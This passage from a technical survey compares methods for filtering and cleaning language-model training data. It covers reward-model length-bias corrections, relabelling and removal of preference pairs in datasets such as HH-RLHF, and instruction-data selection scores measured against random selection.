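Models trained on scores from the two length corrections had higher win rates after adjusting for answer length, but usually lower ordinary win rates. With GRM as the scorer, for instance, the length penalty raised Llama 3's adjusted rate from 37.5% to 44.5% and lowered its ordinary rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. The ordinary rate tends to favour long answers, so part of that fall may be intended. The neuron method improved both rates in most cases, but many of its gains were only one or two points and could be noise.

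A correction can also shift the problem to an unmeasured feature. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a reward model and an added length penalty. As they raised the penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the drop. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the original model's level.

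A likely reason is that expressing doubt makes an answer longer, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores. Reinforcement learning pushes a model much harder towards high scores than a single round of filtering does, so the effect on filtered data may be smaller. But a filter with a length penalty could favour the same short, overconfident answers.

The researchers also retested two published corrections with best-of-n selection, which is closer to filtering. On one set of prompts, removing the length trend cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04 when responses to different prompts were pooled. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four strongest models now gave higher scores to shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before the correction. On mathematics problems,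 all five gave higher scores to longer answers, and in one case the accuracy of the selected answers fell by 3.6 points. A correction that appears to work on pooled responses can therefore make selection within each prompt worse.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that benchmark scores alone can't rule out such failures. They construct four cases that share the same reward model, correction and benchmark results, and differ only in the starting language model. In one case the correction succeeds cleanly, in another it helps but shifts some of the bias to another feature, and in the other two the trained model gets worse. None of the 30 published works they examined on correcting reward bias reported enough to show that a correction had removed a bias without side effects. They recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery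 as well as correctness. The developer of a data filter could first compare those features in the kept and discarded responses, before training anything.

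## Preference dialogues: cleaning methods compared

Developers use preference pairs to train reward models and to train chatbots directly. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so a filter can compare their scores without correcting for offsets between prompts. But the filter has more to check, because each example contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better.

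Anthropic published HH-RLHF, one of the most widely used collections, in 2022. Crowdworkers talked to its models and chose between two replies. In one part of the dataset, they asked for help or advice and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the less harmful one. The two parts have about 169,000 pairs in total.

### Defects in HH-RLHF

Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) produced a cleaned version called CHH-RLHF in *Elephant in the Room*. They ignored the original labels and had GPT-4 choose the better response in each pair four times. The table shows their results for a training set of 76,256 pairs.

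| Finding | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 agreed with the label at least three times | 51,714 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4 preferred the other response at least three times | 20,938 | 27.5% |
| GPT-4 split two against two | 2,368 | 3.1% |
| The chosen response was toxic | 634 | 0.8% |
| The two responses were identical | 548 | 0.7% |
| One response was empty | 54 | 0.1% |

They kept the pairs in the first two rows, apparently with GPT-4's choice as the new label, and removed the rest. This removed less than 5% of the data but reversed more than a quarter of the labels. In one of the toxic pairs, the preferred response tells a user to "get a new mom".

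The 27.5% figure is not the crowdworkers' error rate. In the harmlessness conversations, crowdworkers picked the less harmful reply, whereas GPT-4 was prompted to weigh helpfulness and harmlessness equally. The prompt template also always listed the originally chosen response first, so any preference GPT-4 had for one position would affect all four votes in the same way. Four votes are also too few to tell when GPT-4 has no preference. If it chose at random, one response would still get at least three of the four votes in 62.5% of cases, and those pairs would stay in the dataset as reliably labelled.

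### Wrong labels and poor responses

Liu and colleagues tested the cleaned data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the reward r(x,y) with a measure of how much more likely the response has become since training began:

β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to response y, π₀(y|x) is the probability that a fixed copy of the starting model gives to it, and β is a constant, often 0.1. For a chosen response a and a rejected response b, the loss is:

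loss = −log sigmoid(β · log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − β · log(π(b|x)/π₀(b|x))).

At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes a 1,000 times more likely and b 1,000 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.22. (Such factors are less extreme than they sound, because the probability of a whole response is a product over all its tokens.)

With this method, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and LLaMA 7B both scored 0.3 to 0.8 points higher when trained on the cleaned data, as measured by the reward model Starling-34B. The two training sets were nearly the same size, so size can't explain the gain. But Starling belongs to a family of models trained on AI feedback, and it may share some of GPT-4's preferences.

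The cleaning dealt with two problems. The first is a wrong label, where the better response is marked as rejected and DPO trains the model to prefer the worse one. The second is a chosen response that is poor even though the label is right, because the rejected response was worse. DPO then makes a bad answer more likely.

Suppose a reward model scores the chosen response 5 and the rejected response 6 in one pair, and −4 and −5 in another. Both responses in the first pair are good, but the label looks wrong, and swapping the labels repairs the pair. In the second pair, both responses are poor, and swapping the labels makes the pair worse because the original label looks right. A filter that checks whether the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one will flag only the first pair, and one that requires the chosen response to score above 0 will flag only the second.

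### Thirteen methods on four datasets

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Several methods flag the same pairs and differ only in whether they remove the pairs or flip their labels.

Two methods use a model judge. GPT-4o scores both responses from 1 to 10, and the label counts as wrong if the rejected response scores higher.

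Six methods use reward models. In the voting methods, six public reward models each vote against a label if they score the rejected response higher. One version acts on a label only when all six models vote against it, and the other acts when at least four do. In the reward-gap method, the researchers train eight reward models on the dataset itself, average the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, and flag the 10% to 40% of pairs with the smallest gaps.

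The remaining five methods use heuristics. Two use a small model to tag each prompt by topic and intent; one then keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most tags, and the other keeps the 6,000 with the most varied tags. Three use a difficulty score, which compares how hard a response is to predict with and without its prompt, much like the ratio in the Aquila-Med pipeline.

The datasets were HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled; PKU-SafeRLHF, which has deliberately harmful prompts; and HelpSteer2. For each cleaned version, Yeh and Li fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses and then trained it with DPO. They compared each resulting model with one trained the same way on the uncleaned data, using GPT-4o's judgments on 200 prompts and the average score from URM, a reward model not used in the cleaning.

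GPT-4o's verdicts appear as a "win-tie rate". If ties count in favour of the cleaned data, as the name suggests, two equally good models would score above 50%. One model had a win-tie rate of 55% even though its average reward had halved, so the table gives the rewards instead. Where it shows two numbers, the first is for removing the flagged pairs and the second is for flipping their labels.

| Method | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
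|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 6.11 / 5.77 | 4.19 / 3.99 | 6.93 / 5.75 | 5.66 / 5.30 |
| Reward gap | 6.33 / 5.25 | 3.89 / 4.11 | 6.48 / 6.13 | 6.53 / 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote | 6.28 / 6.84 | 4.05 / 4.02 | 3.27 / 3.20 | 5.21 / 5.37 |
| Majority vote | 7.29 / 7.01 | 4.25 / 4.03 | 8.48 / 3.18 | 6.83 / 5.46 |
| Most tags | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
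| Most varied tags | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty gap | 5.82 / 5.33 | 3.99 / 4.07 | 7.11 / 5.23 | 6.75 / 5.50 |

Cleaning raised the average reward in only 22 of the 52 comparisons, and in one of those by 0.005. Removing the pairs flagged by a majority vote was the only method that helped on all four datasets. UltraFeedback was the hardest dataset to improve. Three methods raised the reward there, but none did when Yeh and Li rescored the answers with another reward model, QRM.

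Flipping labels raised the reward in 3 of 20 cases, and removing the same pairs worked better than flipping them in 16 of 20. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had bad prompts that flipping can't fix, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Others had correct labels, which flipping makes wrong.

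### How far the results carry over

Yeh and Li also tested majority-vote removal with seven preference-training algorithms besides DPO. Across all eight, it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of algorithm and dataset. One of the two failures was large, with the HelpSteer2 reward falling from 6.92 to 4.31 under an algorithm called CPO.

The method worked less well with other base models. With Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, it always helped on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but on the other two datasets it helped in only 3 of 8 cases, and one of those gains was only 0.004. Selecting the prompts with the most tags helped in 7 of 16 cases with these models, no better than chance.

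Individual results in the benchmark should be read with caution because training appears to be unstable. Removing the 10% of HelpSteer2 pairs with the smallest reward gaps lowered the average reward from 6.51 to 5.66, and removing the next 10% as well raised it back to 6.53. Each step removed fewer than 900 pairs, which seems too few to explain such large changes. Yeh and Li checked their results with other reward models, but that doesn't show how much the results would change if training were repeated. For the reward-gap and difficulty-gap methods, they also reported the best of four removal rates, which biases the comparison in favor of those methods.

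The larger problem is the lack of a random-subset control. Keeping the 6,000 prompts with the most tags leaves less than 4% of HH-RLHF, yet the reward rose from 6.00 to 6.72. With one pass through the data in batches of 64, the DPO stage has about 94 updates instead of about 2,500. The model may have improved because it trained less on old and often mediocre responses, in which case 6,000 random pairs would have worked too.

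### What several reward models add

Voting helps if the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of six models judges a pair correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. A single model would wrongly flag 30% of the correct labels, while a majority of at least four would flag only 7%. The majority would catch 74% of the wrong labels, compared with 12% for a unanimous vote. In practice the models are not fully independent, and three of the six in PrefCleanBench come from the same base model, Gemma 2 27B.

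Yeh and Li conclude that several judges work better than one. The benchmark results support majority voting with these six models, but they don't isolate the effect of the number of judges, because the single judge was a prompted GPT-4o and not one of the six. The reward-gap method, which averages eight models, did much worse than the majority vote. Those eight were trained on the same data, which suggests that the variety of models matters more than the number.

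The result for the unanimous vote is harder to explain. It flags only a subset of what the majority vote flags, which should be the clearest errors. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward was 6.32 with nothing removed, 3.27 with the unanimous cases removed, and 8.48 with all the majority cases removed. Two other reward models gave the same order, so the choice of scorer doesn't explain the low score. Either the training run without the unanimous cases went badly, or the unanimous vote does something other than find wrong labels.

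Yeh and Li suggest that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to guess and keeps about half of the pairs, while mixed votes from six models make removal more likely. But if all six guessed, at least four would vote against the label only 34% of the time, making removal less likely than with a single judge. Their explanation could still hold if GPT-4o often gave both responses the same score, because tied pairs are kept.

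### RIP: judging a prompt by its worst response

If many flagged pairs have bad prompts, a filter could target those prompts directly. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) do this in *R.I.P* with Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP). They assume that an unclear prompt leads to poor responses and to responses that differ widely in quality. RIP therefore keeps a prompt only if its rejected response is long enough and scores high enough, and the gap between the chosen and rejected scores is small.

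In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts from WildChat. ArmoRM scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became its preference pair. Yu and colleagues set all three cut-offs at the median, which left 4,538 prompts, and trained the same Llama model on them with DPO.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
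|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 20.9 | 21.3 | 33.1 |
| All 20,000 prompts | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Prompts rated useful by Llama 3.1 405B | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| Pairs with similar wording | 49.0 | 42.6 | 43.7 |
| RIP | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

RIP raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.4 points. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 8.7 on Arena-Hard in their abstract, but their results table shows a gain of 5.2, from 37.9 to 43.1. The abstract's 9.9% gain on WildBench matches the relative increase from 41.5 to 45.6, which is 4.1 points. RIP clearly beats other filters only on AlpacaEval 2, and its lead on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error.

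The controls are better than those in PrefCleanBench. Filtering a larger pool down to 20,000 prompts gave an AlpacaEval 2 score of 58.5, about ten points higher than with 20,000 unfiltered prompts. An appendix also includes a random half of the data, as the baseline for another filter. On a validation set scored by ArmoRM, training on that half gave 0.1820, compared with 0.1830 for all the data and 0.1898 for RIP, so having fewer examples did not help by itself. Keeping every prompt but choosing a less bad rejected response raised the score only to 0.1842.

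RIP also worked with Llama 3.3 70B, raising its Arena-Hard score from 70.5 to 82.9. When prompts for the 70B model were selected using the 8B model's responses, the score was 76.7. Filtering with the smaller model therefore produced half the gain, though part of the benefit depends on matching the prompts to the model being trained.

It is less clear that RIP works by removing bad prompts. In an earlier version of *R.I.P*, GPT-4 rated 31.6% of the original prompts as low quality and none of those that passed the filter. In the later version, a prompt counted as low quality only if GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B both rated it that way, and the shares were 22.9% before filtering and 8.9% after. A stricter definition should not have found more bad prompts after filtering, so these ratings evidently depend a lot on the details of the procedure.

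If RIP also kept 23% of the prompts in that check, its recall was about 91%, but its precision was only 27%, compared with 23% for removing prompts at random. Nearly three quarters of the prompts it removed were therefore acceptable to at least one of the judges.

Many of the removed prompts were reasonable requests for short answers. One cluster of 646 prompts asked for a brief, ready-to-send chat message. Its responses had above-average scores, but about 90% of the rejected responses were short. On HelpSteer2, where people had rated the responses, the best version of RIP used only the length rule. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.2 to 34.6, but training on data filtered this way gives a model few examples of short answers.

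### Filtered DPO: comparing the chosen response with the model's own

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, target poor chosen responses, which they argue are more harmful than rejected responses that are actually good. When DPO makes a bad response more likely, that probability has to come from other responses, including better ones, whereas a model that becomes less likely to give one good response still has many others.

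Before each pass through the data, the model being trained writes its own response to every prompt. A reward model scores this response and the chosen one. If the model's own response scores higher, the pair is dropped for good:

drop the pair if r(x, model's response) > r(x, chosen response).

The filter's threshold rises as the model improves. It keeps a chosen response that scores 2 when the model's own attempt scores 1.5, but removes it once the model can write one that scores 2.3. Like the third step of MoDS, the filter depends on what the model can already do.

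To test this on HH-RLHF, Morimura and colleagues kept the original responses for 25% of the data. For the rest, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote both responses and an OpenAssistant reward model labelled them. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before DPO. Filtering raised the win rate from 54.3% to 62.8% on the helpfulness part and from 89.1% to 94.4% on the harmlessness part. The differences are real, since these are averages of three runs with small errors.

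The OpenAssistant model that supplied most of the labels was also one of the two graders, so those labels were all correct by its standard. The experiment therefore mainly tests the filter on poor responses. The main comparison was with ordinary DPO on all the pairs, and a random-subset control would have been useful here too.

### Cleaning data with a model trained on the same data

Filtered DPO trains its reward model on the same preference pairs that the model then filters, and the reward-gap method does the same with its eight models. This can work when errors are random. If annotators usually prefer correct answers and occasionally click the wrong button, a reward model learns the usual pattern, and the mistaken clicks stand out as exceptions to it.

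Filtering by reward gap fails when the annotators' errors are consistent. Suppose annotators prefer the longer answer in 80% of pairs, whether or not it is better. A reward model trained on their choices learns to favour length, and the pairs with the smallest gaps will include many where an annotator rightly chose the shorter answer. The filter then removes these correct labels, which strengthens the bias. The model is also trained on the same labels it is used to check, so it may memorise some of the wrong ones. Developers could prevent this by training on one half of the data and scoring the other, but both halves would still contain the annotators' biases.

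Filtered DPO is less exposed to wrong labels than the reward-gap method because it checks whether the chosen response beats a new one from the model being trained, not whether the label is right. But its reward model can still score the new response higher for a bad reason, such as length, and the method then discards a better human response.

Outside reward models reduce the problem but don't remove it. ArmoRM, one of the six voters in PrefCleanBench, had trained partly on HelpSteer data. QRM, which Yeh and Li used to check the results, comes from the same family as another voter and may share its preferences. GPT-4 may likewise have shared ChatGPT's preferences in the AlpaGasus tests. GPT-4o's verdicts are a partial safeguard. Yeh and Li found that these verdicts agreed well with human judgments, but they checked only 50 HH-RLHF prompts.

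Yeh and Li also warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, since a label that most reward models reject could be an honest preference. Their benchmark can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are wrong. They propose a test set with some human-verified labels, which would let researchers measure how many errors each method finds and how many correct labels it removes.

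## Pools of a million examples: filters against random selection

Most of the filters described so far chose from pools of 10,000 to 300,000 examples, but developers of chat models often start with millions. These larger pools mix chat, code, mathematics and reading comprehension from many sources, and scoring every example takes a lot of computing time. Random selection takes almost none and roughly preserves the mixture, so a filter is worth using only if it clearly outperforms random selection.

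Three papers from 2024 and 2025 compared filters with random selection, using models that are now out of date. All three tested a score called instruction-following difficulty (IFD).

### Instruction-following difficulty

*From Quantity to Quality* (2023) introduced IFD, which compares how hard an answer is to predict with and without its question:

IFD = (average loss per token on the answer, given the question) / (average loss per token on the answer alone).

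Suppose an answer has a loss of 2.0 on its own. If the question lowers the loss to 0.4, IFD is 0.2, and the model can already predict the answer well from the question. If the question lowers it only to 1.8, IFD is 0.9, and the model presumably has more to learn. If IFD is 1 or above, the question doesn't help the model predict the answer, and the two may not belong together.

The method therefore keeps the examples with the highest scores below 1. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) still uses it. Its pipeline briefly trains a model on a varied subset, scores every example, discards those at 1 or above, and keeps the top tenth of the rest, about 1.75 million examples.

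Aquila-Med used the same ratio to check whether a doctor's reply followed from the conversation, and treated a ratio near 1 as a warning sign. This points to a weakness of IFD, since a score of 0.95 can mean either that the task is hard or that the answer has little to do with the question. When ChatGPT rated samples of Alpaca instructions from the top and bottom 5% of IFD scores, it rated the top group as deeper and more complex but less clear.

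On small pools the method looked good. IFD is the score behind the self-guided selection that nearly matched MoDS on Alpaca.

### Six methods against five random draws

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested IFD and five other methods on two much larger pools. OpenHermes2.5 has over a million examples from 16 sources, most of them synthetic. WildChat supplied about 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. The researchers considered outside scorers too expensive at this scale, so they used only methods in which the model scores the data itself and tested no reward models.

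Cross-entropy selection keeps the examples that the model predicts least well. SelectIT has the model rate each example and takes its confidence into account. LESS selects examples that would change the model's weights in the same direction as a set of reference examples would. DiverseEvol repeatedly adds examples unlike those it has already chosen. ZIP favors examples that a compression program can't shrink much, a sign that they contain little repetition.

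Each method chose 10,000 examples from each pool, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B on them. They also trained on five random draws of 10,000. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks. IFEval counts twice in the average because it has a strict and a loose score.

| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama 3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
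| Random, worst of five | 57.04 | 51.64 | 58.52 | 52.79 |
| Random, best of five | 59.26 | 54.01 | 59.55 | 54.35 |
| LESS | 55.50 | 50.79 | 53.81 | 53.52 |
| IFD | 55.13 | 48.69 | 57.43 | 53.08 |
| SelectIT | 57.99 | 51.79 | 58.72 | 51.15 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.02 | 47.59 | 60.39 | 54.10 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.58 | 53.45 | 59.70 | 52.06 |
| ZIP | 58.76 | 52.89 | 60.50 | 54.59 |
| All data | 59.73 | 57.17 | 61.65 | 54.58 |

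Of the 24 results for the six methods, five are above the best of five random draws and ten are below the worst. A method exactly as good as random selection would beat all five draws one time in six and lose to all five equally often, so we would expect about four results at each end. The five wins are therefore consistent with luck, but the ten losses, three of them from IFD, suggest that some of these methods select worse data than random selection does.

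Xia and colleagues also ran significance tests and found no method significantly better than random selection. These tests are weak evidence because they appear to pool scores from benchmarks whose typical results range from below 40 to above 80, and a real gain of one or two points would be hard to detect in that spread. The range of the random draws is more informative. On OpenHermes, the best and worst draws differ by more than two points, which is larger than many of the gains other researchers have reported over a single random subset.

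Some of the methods were also at a disadvantage. LESS needs reference examples from a target task, but the researchers gave it 1,000 random examples from the pool. They also simplified DiverseEvol, because the original version would have needed over a terabyte of memory.

### Smaller pools, more benchmarks

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) used smaller pools, from 15,000 to 196,000 examples, but varied more conditions. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four datasets (Alpaca, Dolly, Evol-Instruct and FLAN) and tested the resulting models on four groups of benchmarks. They compared random selection with four other methods: IFD, taking the longest responses, GPT-3.5 ratings in the style of AlpaGasus, and DEITA. DEITA's scorer is the closest to a reward model in these three papers, though it was trained on ChatGPT's ratings rather than human preferences.

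On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers to general requests, only DEITA consistently beat random selection. Its lead shrank by about 15% when the number of examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000. IFD was the best method on Dolly with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a developer who used the smaller size as a trial would have chosen the wrong method for the larger one.

The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random selection did worst on the exam questions in MMLU but was competitive on an average of seven tests. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on all the data beat every selection method. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports similar variation in newer experiments, where IFD beat DEITA on AlpacaEval 2.0 but did worse on the reasoning tests in BBH.

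As a control, Diddee and Ippolito drew random examples only from those that no method had selected. Models trained on these did worse than the others in most tests. The methods therefore do identify some useful examples, but random selection from the full pool picks up enough of them to compete.

Scoring could also cost more than it saved. For Alpaca, training on all 52,000 examples cost about $16 in rented computing time. Scoring them cost $13 with GPT-3.5, $34 with DEITA, and $111 with IFD.

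New methods continue to beat random selection in the papers that introduce them. In *InstructDiff* (2026), the paper's own method scored 29.80 on mathematics, against 27.94 for random selection from the same 100,000 examples. Superfilter, an older method that computes IFD with a much smaller model, scored below random selection both on mathematics (27.51) and on general instructions (6.61 against 7.20).

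### Selecting from 5.8 million examples

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, worked at a scale closer to that of real chat models. They used the datasets behind Tülu 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They skipped the sampling that its developers had used to balance the datasets and removed only exact duplicates, which left 5,817,792 examples. About 71% came from Open Orca and another 23% from FLAN.

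They chose 10,000 examples at a time, trained Llama 2 7B on them for two passes, and ran seven tests: MMLU, BBH, school mathematics (GSM8K), programming, reading comprehension (SQuAD), questions in several languages (TyDiQA) and chat (AlpacaEval). They then repeated the experiment with a random sample of 200,000 examples as the pool. Ordinary random selection draws mostly from the two dominant sources, so they also tested balanced random selection, which draws equally from each source until that source runs out.

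The best method, RDS+, selects examples that resemble the target task. It starts with a few sample questions and answers from that task, between 8 for GSM8K and 500 for SQuAD. The model that is about to be trained reads each sample and produces a vector for every token. RDS+ averages these vectors, giving token i of a text with L tokens the weight

w(i) = i / (1 + 2 + … + L).

In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because their vectors also reflect the text before them. RDS+ computes a vector for every example in the pool in the same way and measures its cosine similarity to each sample. It then cycles through the samples, each time adding the example left in the pool that is most similar to the current sample. For GSM8K, which has eight samples, it selects 1,250 of the 10,000 examples for each.

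For RDS+ and the other methods that use sample questions, the researchers selected separate data and trained a separate model for each test. The last column of the table shows an experiment in which they used each method to select a single set of 326,000 examples for all seven tests. The two embedding methods work like RDS+ but use ready-made text models. The high-loss method keeps the examples that are hardest for the model to predict, and the middle-loss method keeps those that are moderately hard.

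| Selection | 10,000 of 200,000 | 10,000 of 5.8 million | 326,000 of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| High loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Embedding, NV | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| Embedding, GTR | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
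| Tülu 2's own mixture | – | – | 49.5 |

With the full pool, RDS+ scored 9.4 points higher than balanced random selection, and IFD scored 5.3 points lower. The random results are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, but the 9.4-point gap is too large to be noise.

A larger pool helped RDS+ and hurt IFD. Choosing 10,000 examples from 200,000 takes the top 5%, while choosing them from 5.8 million takes the top 0.2%. The smaller fraction should be even better if the score measures what the developer wants, but more of the selected examples will be odd ones if the score measures that only loosely.

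### Relevance and quality

RDS+ uses examples of the tests, and IFD does not. Its success shows that relevant data help, but doesn't show that it can recognise good data. Nearly two thirds of its 9.4-point lead comes from two tests, AlpacaEval (53.5 against 29.0) and GSM8K (33.9 against 16.5). Only a small part of the pool resembles school mathematics problems, so random selection picks few of them.

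Ivison and colleagues partly tested this by replacing the samples with prompts from elsewhere. With 326,000 examples, samples from WildChat gave an average of 47.8, barely above balanced random selection. Samples from Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, gave 50.4, nearly as good as samples from the tests themselves. They conclude that a high-quality set of samples can produce data that work well on unseen tasks.

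Their other experiment doesn't support that conclusion. They selected 939,000 of the 4.8 million examples behind a newer model, Tülu 3, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on them. Selection guided by samples from the tests scored 76.1, balanced random selection 74.7, and selection guided by samples from Arena-Hard 67.3. The Arena-Hard version was the best on AlpacaEval, which tests chat, but scored about 20 points below random selection on both TyDiQA and SQuAD, which test finding short answers in a passage.

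In a later retest, *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 2 7B on 500 to 10,000 examples, with three runs per setting. RDS+ was best on GSM8K. LESS, this time with proper reference examples, was best on three of the other four tests. Random selection often did worse than these methods with 500 examples but caught up on several tests as the number of examples grew.

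They also divided the pool into ten groups by similarity to the target task and trained on 500 examples from each. With LESS, more similar groups reliably gave a lower loss on the target examples. With RDS+, the relationship was weak, and on BBH the least similar group gave the lowest loss. On another pool, however, RDS+ matched or beat LESS.

Nayak and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the best selection can gain over a random one. The main term of this limit shrinks in proportion to B^(−1/d), where B is the number of selected examples and d is the number of dimensions in their vectors. This fits the pattern in the experiments but gives little indication of how quickly the gain shrinks. With only 10 dimensions, halving the main term would take 1,024 times as many examples, and real vectors have thousands of dimensions. The proof also assumes a much simpler loss function than a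 language model has.

### The cost of scoring the pool

To compare costs, Ivison and colleagues estimated that a model with N parameters needs about 6N arithmetic operations per token in training and 2N when it only reads a text. By their formulas, scoring a pool of P examples with RDS+ costs as much as training on P/3 of them. For this pool, that is about 1.9 million examples. (The formula seems to count the reading pass twice, so the real cost may be half that.)

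A developer who wants only 10,000 examples would therefore use nearly 200 times as much computation to choose them as to train on them. The same total computation would be enough to train on 1.9 million random examples. The researchers found that RDS+ becomes worth the extra computation at about 326,000 selected examples. At that point, its average score of 50.9 matched the 50.8 from training on the whole pool, with roughly 40% of the computation.

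A smaller model can score the examples with less compute. Eight models averaged 61.9 when Qwen2.5 1.5B selected their data and 63.0 when Llama 2 7B did.

### How a quality score narrows a mixed dataset

IFD's 5.3-point loss to balanced random selection comes almost entirely from SQuAD, where it scored 46.6 against 78.0. With 326,000 examples, its SQuAD score fell to 17.0. On the other six tests, the average difference between the two methods is about one point. On AlpacaEval, IFD scored much higher, at 44.6 against 29.0.

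The likely reason is that IFD selected a disproportionate amount of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. High-loss selection favoured FLAN, which consists largely of short language tasks. (The paper's text reverses the two datasets, but its chart caption and the test scores fit this version.) A model trained mostly on chat learns to answer in full sentences. SQuAD scoring compares the model's words with a reference answer of a few words, so correct but long answers score lower.

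Small differences between sources are enough to cause this. Suppose a pool has 900,000 reading questions with an average score of 0.6 and 100,000 chats with an average of 0.8, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. Chats make up 10% of the pool, but they would be about 96% of the top 10,000. They could score higher for reasons other than quality, such as length. Reward scores have a similar problem because much of their variation is between prompts.

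To prevent this, Xia and colleagues sorted OpenHermes into clusters by topic and took the highest-scoring examples from each, which improved six of eight results. The largest improvement was for Qwen2 with cross-entropy scoring, which favours long answers to simple requests. Qwen2's GSM8K score was 72.4 before fine-tuning, 55.0 after fine-tuning on examples selected without clusters, and 81.1 with clusters.

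Xia and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than quality. I would draw a narrower conclusion, because none of the four quality methods beat the average of the random draws, even with clustering. Clustering undid the damage the scores did by making the selection less diverse, but the scores gave no measurable benefit beyond that. A score that tracked quality better might still help.

### Long responses and answer-heavy examples

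Xia and colleagues then replaced the quality scores with length, taking the longest examples from each cluster. With Llama 3, this gave scores of 56.23 on OpenHermes and 55.51 on WildChat, compared with 54.01 and 54.35 for the best random draws. With Qwen2, it made no clear difference. When they selected 50,000 examples instead of 10,000 for Llama 3, selecting by length still beat every random draw on WildChat but not on OpenHermes.

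Selecting long responses does well partly because this comparison fixes the number of examples rather than the amount of text, and ten thousand long examples contain far more tokens than ten thousand average ones. Long responses are also more likely to show intermediate steps, and clustering kept the data varied. On OpenHermes, nearly two thirds of Llama 3's gain over the average random draw came from IFEval, the benchmark that counts twice. Diddee and Ippolito, who took the longest responses without clustering, found no consistent advantage over random selection.

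In October 2026, Necula and colleagues compared low, middle and high groups with about the same amount of text. The best of their four measures was

response ratio = tokens in the response / tokens in the prompt.

The other three were total length, the similarity between prompt and response, and the rarity of the words in the response. With both models (Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and both datasets, the group with the highest response ratios gave the lowest loss on held-out answers.

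To separate the effects of response ratio and similarity, the researchers removed the examples with the highest response ratios from FLAN and regrouped the rest by similarity. The middle similarity group, previously the best, lost its advantage. Removing the most similar examples instead hardly changed the results for response ratio.

Examples in the high-ratio group tend to have shorter prompts and longer responses than the rest. One FLAN prompt asks for a positive restaurant review, and the response is a whole review. Another includes a review and asks for its sentiment, and the response is the single word "positive". The median prompt in the high group had 44 tokens and the median response had 24.5, compared with 113.5 and 3 in the rest of the data.

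These medians also suggest a simpler explanation than quality, which is the amount of response text. The model learns mainly from predicting the response, but the researchers matched the groups on total prompt and response tokens. Responses made up roughly a third of the text in the high group and 3% in the others, so the high group gave the model perhaps ten times as much to learn from. That is a good reason to prefer such examples when training time is limited, but it doesn't mean that each answer is better. A filter based on the ratio would also remove most classification and reading tasks, which could narrow the data much as IFD did.

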